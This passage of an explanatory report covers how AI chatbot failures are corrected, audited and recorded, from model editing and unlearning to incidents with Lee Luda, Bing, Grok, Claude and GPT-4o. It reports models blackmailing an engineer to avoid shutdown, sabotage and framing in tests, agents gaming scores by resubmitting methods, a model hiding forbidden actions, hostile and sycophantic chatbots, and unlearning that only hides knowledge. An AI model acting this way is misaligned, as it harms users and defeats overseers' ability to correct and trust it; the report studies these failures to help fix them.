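C records which inputs the component receives when the model reads ordinary text. The formula uses it to concentrate the change on inputs that other sentences seldom use. Suppose a component has two weights and one output, k is (1, 1), and the output for k has to rise by 1. In ordinary text the two inputs vary independently, with an average square of 9 for the first and 1 for the second. The formula adds 0.1 to the first weight and 0.9 to the second, which raises the output for k by exactly 1. The output for an unrelated sentence with the input (3, 0) rises by only 0.3. Adding 0.5 to each weight would also raise the output for k by 1, but it would raise the output for the unrelated sentence by 1.5.

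Small disturbances still add up, and some edits do serious damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that a single edit with ROME could occasionally ruin a model's performance on unrelated tasks. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tested editing methods under more realistic conditions. Many earlier tests had given the model the correct preceding words when checking each word of its answer. When models had to write the whole answer themselves, edits succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, whereas earlier work had reported more than 95 per cent. The methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row.

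Edits also tend not to spread to related facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, but Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that edited models often missed such consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the editing methods they tried. One reason may be that facts are distributed across a model, as found in related work that Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

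The editing method ROME would also be hard to apply to a failure like Tay's. It needs a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and a wrong answer to correct, but a habit of insulting people has no such subject.

#### Removing what a model has learned

Unlearning methods train a model to forget a body of text, such as instructions for computer attacks, while keeping its other abilities. Developers usually measure success by how badly the model then does on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the forgetting extended beyond the training text, it seemed to work like a backdoor, a special response to a particular trigger.

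Researchers can test whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only hid it. They make the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on some of them, and ask about the rest. Facts left out of the retraining can come back only if the model still had them. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* and recovered 88 per cent of the original accuracy. An unlearned model may therefore be adequate when people only ask it casual questions, but unsafe to release in a form that they can train further.

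### Whether corrective training carries over

Developers can't train a chatbot on every situation it will meet, so the value of a correction depends on whether it generalises, or carries over to new situations. Anthropic studied this using a failure it found in its Claude 4 models in 2025. In tests with a fictional scenario, a model working as a company's AI agent read emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. This is misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

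In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first considered three possible causes of the misbehaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now think the gap was mostly responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations with a user, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act. If the reward training had caused the misbehaviour, more of that training should have made it worse, but the model's behaviour improved.

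In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a piece of science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think that models fall back on such stories when their safety training doesn't cover a situation.

#### Examples and reasons

The obvious correction was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios like those in the test. The researchers had Claude write thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, kept only answers that rejected the unethical option, and trained the model on about 10,000 of them. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

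| Training material | Size (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Imitations of the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Imitations with good actions and ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing Claude the right action nearly 10,000 times made little difference. To get better answers, the researchers added a system prompt that told Claude to think about its ethical position, then deleted the prompt before training Claude on the answers. Claude learned to give that kind of answer without the prompt.

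The advice dataset worked as well as the larger set of imitations, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. In its conversations the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so they don't resemble the tests much. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the last stage of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that stage, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

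Training on imitations of the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests themselves but did not improve the model's results in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such imitations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

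Other material that was unlike the tests also helped. In one experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another, the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, and the test results improved faster even though the model never needed the tools. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reward training.

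These experiments used Anthropic's own models and a few kinds of temptation. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards, or that a rate of zero on their tests guarantees good behaviour elsewhere. The same training may also affect models differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training if they had been trained on different documents beforehand.

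#### Automated repair

Anthropic has also tested whether AI agents can find such corrections themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included deception, flattery, invented claims and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

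Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After another model checked the code for rule-breaking, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five public tests. The agent never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

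The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is half of the possible improvement, or a share of 0.5. The researchers combined the shares from each test with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method with no improvement on one test gets a combined score of zero.

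The best methods achieved between 26 per cent (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for exploiting faulty rewards) of the possible improvement. For all ten faults, the top method also improved scores on a test the agents had never known about. The improvements held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, in conversations where another AI invented new ways to provoke the fault. Agents that optimised for only one test did not find corrections that generalised.

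The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. For deception, the agents' best methods averaged 85 per cent across several runs, compared with 20 per cent for the average human proposal. That comparison favours the agents because it uses their best methods but the average human one. According to Anthropic's summary, the best automated method for deception was 20 per cent better than the best human one. The people had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tested about 150 methods per fault. The study is therefore stronger evidence that automated trial and error can find good corrections than that the agents have better ideas than people.

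Lindsey (2026), who researches the inner workings of models at Anthropic, was less encouraging in December's *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

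This is compatible with the two earlier studies. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on imitations of the test, and the agents in the other study could select from many attempts and knew which fault they were correcting. The successes show that some corrective training generalises, but developers can't assume that a particular correction will, so they have to test each one.

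### How to check a fix

Suppose the kettle shop has corrected the model that promised customers refunds. The shop should first rerun each of the original conversations many times with the same settings. If the model still promises refunds, the fix has failed and needs no further testing. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the fix worked, especially if the shop trained the model on the same conversations.

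The shop should then vary the test cases to include customers who ask for their "money back", complain in French, or mention refunds only after 20 messages about limescale. It should also check whether the model now promises free kettles instead of refunds. Some test customers should be entitled to a refund, since a model that now refuses everybody would pass every other test.

#### Damage to other abilities

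Checks of unrelated abilities need to be sensitive enough to detect moderate harm. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. In an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, all ten of the chosen corrections still lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The correction for exploiting faulty rewards, the most successful of the ten, also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

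These methods passed because the instruction test had only 200 prompts, and the rule rejected a method only if the margins of error before and after training did not overlap. A method therefore failed only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Each drop alone could have been chance, but all ten scores fell. If the corrections had no real effect and the tests were independent, that would happen about once in 1,000 times. The tests were not fully independent, since they used the same prompts and some of the same models, but the pattern still suggests that the corrections made the models worse at following instructions.

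A developer can learn more from the same 200 prompts by comparing each answer before and after the correction. Suppose the correction breaks 30 answers that used to be right and repairs 10 that used to be wrong, lowering accuracy by 10 percentage points. If the correction made no difference overall, a split at least that bad among 40 changed answers would occur about once in 900 times. The overlap rule could miss this loss.

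#### An audit the fix was not built to pass

Even a large set of tests loses value when developers use it to choose among corrections. If 150 methods are equally good and chance moves each score by about 3 points, the highest-scoring one will typically look about 8 points better than it is. In the automated study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

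The last check should therefore be an audit that was not used to design or choose the fix. Ideally, different people run it, look for any misbehaviour instead of only the original fault, and don't know which examples the developers used for training. These auditors can also look inside the model. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons (a network's computing units) of further-trained models with those of the originals, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

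An audit is no longer an independent check once someone optimises for it. In the main part of the automated study, the researchers did not use the AI-run conversations to select methods, so the conversations were a fair test. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it achieved 65 per cent of the possible improvement, close to the released model's 72 per cent. But this time Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the AI-run conversations, so the result probably overstates how similar the corrected model is to the released one in other respects.

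*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research of this kind could persuade people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. One precaution is to reserve an audit for the final candidate and create a new audit if that candidate fails, because the people or agents who design the next correction will know what the old one contained.

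## Public chatbot failures after Tay and how they were recorded

When a company repairs a chatbot, its engineers learn what broke, but other developers depend on what the company, a regulator or a reporter publishes. Several later failures were better documented than Tay's, and they had very different causes. Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot, took its replies from strangers' private messages. Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile in long conversations. Grok, the chatbot on X (formerly Twitter), received instructions that its developers had already retired. In 2025, server faults at Anthropic degraded the answers of models that had not changed.

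### Lee Luda's borrowed sentences

On 23 December 2020, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot, which had the persona of a 20-year-old female university student, attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Users soon posted screenshots of hateful replies. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) quotes one in which the chatbot said it hated lesbians and found them creepy. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* lists similar replies about disabled people, Black people and the subway seats reserved for pregnant women.

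Scatter Lab's chatbot Lee Luda also gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers, as Kim (2021) reported in The Korea Times. The public learned from these disclosures that Scatter Lab had built the chatbot using couples' private messages from Science of Love, another of its apps, which analysed the messages for signs of affection.

South Korea's privacy regulator investigated and explained how the chatbot worked more clearly than anything the company published. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the regulator found that Scatter Lab trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. The company put another 100 million messages, all from women in their twenties, into a database, and the chatbot answered by choosing one of them.

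A hateful reply was therefore probably a sentence that somebody had once typed to a friend or partner, possibly about a different subject. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab said the database held separate, independent sentences. A message calling cockroaches creepy could have become an answer about lesbians. Scatter Lab's engineers could have checked by reading the messages around the sentence in the original chat. If the subject was cockroaches, the method of matching replies to questions was at fault, but if it was lesbians, the company had stored a prejudiced remark and needed to delete it.

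Scatter Lab's chief executive denied that Lee Luda was another Tay, saying the software did not immediately learn from conversations with users. Microsoft never made clear whether Tay did. Lee Luda's case resembles Smerity's theory that the offensive material was in Tay's data before launch.

The company had tested for abuse. In *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (2021), an interview seven months after the withdrawal, the chief executive described a six-month trial with about 2,000 people, whose conversations were used to compile a list of banned words. But 820,000 people went on to use the chatbot. If one user in 10,000 thinks of a particular way to provoke it, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one of 2,000 testers will try it, whereas about 82 of the 820,000 users will.

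Scatter Lab suspended the service on about 12 January 2021. Three days later it decided to discard the database and the model, but to wait until the official investigations were over, which kept the evidence intact for the regulator. In April the regulator ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for misusing personal information, not for the hateful replies. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded affected users between 100,000 and 400,000 won each, and Scatter Lab has appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

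Iruda officially returned on 27 October 2022 with a model that composes its own sentences. The new software blocks sentences that people wrote, and detects and penalises abusive users. Lee, in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, reports that 99.56 per cent of a random sample of replies were safe, against a target of 99 per cent. At that rate, a user who received 300 replies would have about a 73 per cent chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply, if the errors were independent. Lee does not give the sample size or define "safe".

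It is also unclear how much personal information the first version revealed. Scatter Lab said it had removed names, numbers and text in the Roman alphabet, and its chief executive said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or "mosaics". The regulator found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages. Both accounts could be right if Scatter Lab cleaned the reply database but not the training data. In its public statements, the company doesn't trace any bad reply to the message it came from.

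### Sydney and the long conversation

Microsoft released a preview of a new Bing on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot built on a language model from OpenAI. The chatbot's development name was Sydney, and it sometimes used that name with the public. Within days, people were posting conversations in which it threatened them or said it loved them. GeekWire reported that the chatbot made basic mistakes and denied them, and that a long conversation with it had left the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose too unsettled to sleep.

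Microsoft responded on 15 February in the first of several posts titled *The new Bing & Edge*. It had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft gave two likely reasons: a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

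Both are plausible because, for every reply, the software sends the model the system prompt (the developer's instructions) and the conversation so far, and the model continues that text. If the system prompt has 1,000 words and each exchange adds 200, the prompt makes up half of the text after five exchanges, a quarter after 15 and one-eleventh after 50. The prompt can still have a large influence when its share is small, but the model has more and more other text to follow. Any hostile reply it gives also becomes part of that text.

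None of this requires the model to learn anything. If a user clears the conversation, the same weights start again from the system prompt. Microsoft relied on this in its remedy, which it announced on 17 February in a second post in the *New Bing & Edge* series. It limited conversations to five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply, and limited each user to 50 turns a day. It also told users to clear the context after each session.

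Microsoft added that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. It had noticed trouble at 15 questions, but 50 messages are 25 turns, so the figure doesn't measure how many conversations reached that point.

Users asked for longer chats. The next week Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 a day, and announced a setting for the chatbot's tone. In its post *The new Bing and Edge*, it said such long sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". By June 2023 the limits were 30 turns per chat and 300 a day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Thirty turns is twice the length at which the trouble had begun, so Microsoft had presumably changed something besides the limit. In the February posts, Microsoft promised improvements to the model but didn't describe them.

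Conversation length may also be an incomplete explanation. Bing's software added web pages to the model's input. When a user who had published the chatbot's hidden instructions asked what it thought of him, it found his posts and called him a potential threat. The search results could have led to that answer even in a short conversation.

In 2016 Microsoft's Peter Lee defended releasing Tay by writing that good AI requires developers to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". Microsoft defended the Bing preview similarly, saying that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". This defence is reasonable when strangers find a trick that nobody at the company would have imagined, but it is weaker for Sydney, because an employee could have tested a two-hour conversation. In November 2022 a member of Microsoft's support forum had already posted hostile replies they had received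 from the chatbot, apparently from an earlier version.

### Grok's retired instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies in public to users who mention its account on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed that morning and stopped the replies later that day.

xAI published its explanation on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to "an upstream code path" had added a set of deprecated instructions to the text that Grok received. Upstream code runs before the model does, and deprecated instructions are ones that developers have retired but not necessarily deleted. Old code had also apparently caused Knight Capital's trading loss. The update was live for 16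 hours.

xAI's engineers then looked for the particular lines responsible by ablation, which means removing parts of a system and testing what changes. They blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. The company removed the retired code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

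This is a proper diagnosis in outline, because it names a fault and a test that supposedly isolated it. But xAI did not publish the test results, and two other facts complicate the diagnosis. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, before the faulty update, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. And on 12 July, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming from the foundation model, meaning the underlying trained model.

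xAI could have separated these causes by running the same 1,000 threads through four versions of Grok, with and without the retired lines and with and without the instruction from the holiday weekend. If 40 replies were offensive with both, 38 with only the retired lines and one with only the weekend instruction, the retired lines would be the main cause. To test Musk's explanation, the engineers could give the retired lines to a different model. If it stayed civil, Grok's weights would share the blame. Retired instructions can do the most damage in a model that is already inclined to follow them.

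### Grok and Tay compared

Grok's failure resembled Tay's, but the mechanisms were different. Both chatbots posted praise for Hitler and echoed hostile users on the same social network for about 16 hours.

| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How users' hostility reached the posts | Users dictated many of them; the source of the others is disputed | The model had instructions to match the tone of the thread |
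| Wording of the posts | Often the user's own | New text in a similar spirit |
| What a user had to do | Find a command and use it | Write something hostile, or in some cases nothing |
| Earlier public version without the fault | None | The version before 7 July, if xAI's account is right |
| Company's explanation | An attack, and an oversight it did not name | A dated update and three lines of instructions |

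Tay and Grok needed different safeguards. Software could have caught the tweets that users dictated to Tay by comparing each reply with the message before it and blocking any that repeated a long stretch of it. Grok's replies would have passed this check because the model wrote them itself. If xAI is right about the cause, deleting three lines would fix Grok, but as far as anyone knows, Tay had no such lines.

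xAI could also have rolled Grok back, whereas Microsoft had no sound public version of Tay to restore.

The Sydney and Grok failures can both be explained without assuming that the chatbots learned from their users. Whether Tay did is still disputed, although its entry in the ATLAS catalogue is written as if the matter were settled. xAI described an effect limited to hate speech "in the same X thread", so someone in a polite thread should have received a polite reply. Within a thread, Grok's earlier replies could still influence its later ones, because they were public posts that it might read before replying again. This resembles what happened with Sydney, except that on X several people could push the conversation in the same direction.

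Some of Grok's Nazi references came without any such prompting, according to Engadget. They are hard to reconcile with xAI's explanation, just as Tay's remark about Ricky Gervais is hard to reconcile with the theory that users dictated its tweets. The line about not fearing to offend, the weekend instruction or the training data could each explain them. xAI didn't publish a count of the offensive posts or say how many followed hostile ones.

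It also didn't explain why the retired instructions were still in the code, or what tests the update had passed. These may be the most useful questions for other developers, because any company can have old instructions left in its code. Automatically running twenty hostile test threads before each release might well have exposed the fault before midnight on 7 July.

### The same model with worse answers

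In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude began to report that its answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that run its models, and denied ever reducing quality because of demand. The model itself had not changed, whereas the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o that spring came from training.

The first was the routing error of 5 August, which affected 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent at its worst. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. An error in a small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30 per cent chance of being affected at least once.

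The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected two versions of Claude Opus until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

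The third was the faulty shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which an older workaround had hidden. Suppose a model gives "Paris", the right answer, a probability of 0.90, "Lyon" 0.06 and everything else 0.04. If the software loses "Paris" before it draws a token, "Lyon" has a 60 per cent chance of being the answer, even though the model's weights are not at fault. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found reports about Opus 3 that fitted it. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

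#### Why the tests stayed green

Anthropic ran standard tests, had engineers check answers by hand, and released changes to small groups first, but none of this caught the faults. One reason is that the tests were too noisy. If a model gets 80 per cent of 1,000 test questions right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. With 0.8 per cent of requests going to the wrong servers, the score would fall by only 0.64 points even if all those answers were wrong. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, which means many damaged answers would still have passed.

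A more basic reason is that a test can find a routing error only if its questions are routed the same way as users' questions. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different equipment. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's routine change in how it distributed traffic. Comparing services could have offered a clue, because a model's weights are unlikely to be the cause if customers of one service complain about it and customers of another don't. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

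*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, records on 12 September that the company had found the causes and was monitoring its fixes. Anthropic marked the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared, although the routing fix had not yet reached some of Amazon's customers. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that the second and third faults affected, or measure how much worse the answers were.

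### What the AI Incident Database counts

Anthropic wrote the history of its own failure, but for most failures the nearest thing to a common record is the AI Incident Database. McGregor (2020) introduced it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* to answer the question "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system?" He modelled it mainly on aviation, where investigators analyse accidents and near misses and file the results in a shared database. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen by a factor of 81 since 1970, which McGregor attributes partly to such records. He also drew on the numbered list of software security weaknesses, which lets everyone refer to a weakness by the same name.

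The database gives each incident a number and groups all the reports about it together. Most reports are news articles. Tay is Incident 6 and Lee Luda is Incident 106. A 2024 copy of the database listed 28 reports on Tay and 13 on Lee Luda. McGregor included several reports for each incident partly because people disagree about causes. He also noted that the number of reports is a rough measure of public interest, and that the most reported incidents tend to be more damaging, more sensational or both.

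The database held 1,460 incidents by 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The database's editors define an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Volunteers send in the reports. Of the 5,866 submissions, 84 per cent came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each, and most of these contributors submitted stories they happened to read.

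An event must therefore pass six filters before it enters the database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone who will publish it. A contributor must then find the report, and an editor must accept it. If half of the events passed each filter, only one in 64 would reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues expect the database to favour sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers over slow harm to people with few resources. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes without attracting attention may never appear in it, whereas a chatbot that causes widespread shock online is almost certain to.

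*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists 39 incidents for Tesla and 36 for Facebook, the two highest totals in its count by company. These totals don't show that the two companies' systems are the most dangerous, because both companies have enormous numbers of users and get close attention from reporters.

Incident entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two from 2024 described one person each. Those from 2025 included individual cases, safety tests and general warnings, and together they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The number of entries therefore grew sixfold, while the number of conversations they represented grew at least 5,000-fold.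 Neither figure measures how the risk to a user changed, because the number of users and the way people reported such cases also changed.

### What the law requires

Governments can require companies to report failures that journalists would miss. Mengesha and colleagues explain two such duties in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 73, companies must report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, to national authorities. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models that the Act considers a systemic risk must report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

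The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 and postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components of other regulated products.

It is less clear whether Article 73 was delayed with them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a delay to the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, but the delayed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*, written before the amendment passed, also lists incident reporting among the obligations that would be delayed. The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems therefore probably has no practical effect as of December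 2026.

The amendment did not postpone the duty for powerful general-purpose models. ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office would still take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. The amendment also gave the office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Grok is such a system, but a repeat of its July 2025 posts might still not require a report, because the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that Mengesha and colleagues think any ordinary reader would call serious.

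California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is narrower. It applies to a few companies at the forefront of AI and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law would normally cover offensive chatbots or faulty servers.

Even when a company has to report a failure, other developers may learn nothing from it. California does not require public disclosure, and no one in the EU has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them. The official findings on Lee Luda were public because South Korea's regulator was enforcing a privacy law. The regulator could investigate how the company had handled its data, which volunteers working from newspaper articles cannot do.

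### Whether another developer could use the records

McGregor wanted engineers to consult the AI Incident Database. He gives the example of a camera system in China that publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after detecting her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. An engineer who reads about this can add pictures of buses with faces on them to the tests for a self-driving car. A news story is enough for this, because the engineer doesn't need to know how the Chinese system worked.

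To find the cause of a similar failure, an engineer would want to know which component was at fault, when the fault was live, how often it produced bad output and how to reproduce it. The companies' own accounts differ a good deal on these points.

| Account | Faulty component | Dates of the fault | Share of output affected | How to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Tay | Not named | The launch day | Not given | Not given |
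| Scatter Lab on Lee Luda | A list of banned words that was too short | Only the dates of the service | Not given for the first version | Not given |
| Microsoft on Bing | The model, in long sessions | Not given | Not given | Ask 15 or more questions |
| xAI on Grok | Three lines of instructions | To the hour | Not given | The lines, but not the threads |
| Anthropic on Claude | Three parts of the serving software | To the day | For one fault of three | Code for one fault |

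Anthropic's account is the most useful to a specialist, because an engineer who uses the same chips and compiler (the program that translates code for the chips) could quickly check for the same error. But degraded answers to programming questions may not count as harm, so the best-documented failure in the table might not qualify for the AI Incident Database. The database selects for harm and publicity, which have little to do with how much anyone knows about the cause. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes news and trade media as the database's main sources, and reporters seldom have access to a company's logs.

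Privacy and security can justify withholding users' conversations and the details of an unfixed weakness, but not the number of bad replies, the date of the faulty change or the results of an ablation.

McGregor designed the database so that other people could add their own classifications to an incident, much as security researchers add technical detail to a numbered weakness. Editors could use these classifications to mark which incidents have a developer's post-mortem and which component the developer blamed. An engineer could then search for, for example, failures caused by old instructions instead of reading every story about an offensive chatbot.

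Even xAI's incomplete account is enough to design a useful test. The kettle shop could instruct a copy of its chatbot to match each customer's tone, send it 100 furious emails, and count the replies that insult the customer. If any do, the shop will know to keep that instruction out of its system prompt.

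## Tracing a chatbot's habits to its training

Anthropic's server faults made a sound model give bad answers. In two cases at OpenAI, the servers worked properly but the model had picked up a bad habit. ChatGPT became excessively flattering in April 2025, and by November it was mentioning goblins unusually often. OpenAI traced both habits largely to the scores it used in training, though the evidence was stronger for the goblins than for the flattery.

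### How several rewards combine

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next fine-tunes the model on example answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on the scores its answers receive. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced in January 2022 that models trained with human involvement had become the default for outside developers.

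OpenAI combines several reward signals. They assess, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The balance between them affects what the model learns. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer. These scores are invented:

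| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 60:40 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the frank answer when user feedback has 20 per cent of the weight, but flattery when it has 40 per cent. Two teams could each propose a change that moves 20 points of weight to user feedback. Each change would pass a test on its own, but combining them would make training favour flattery.

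In December 2016, long before ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described the general danger that a program with a badly specified reward will put collecting that reward ahead of other measures of success.

### GPT-4o's flattery

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it since May 2024. The update of 25 April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

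Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested a handful of them on some users, giving different groups different versions and comparing the results. The winning version was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

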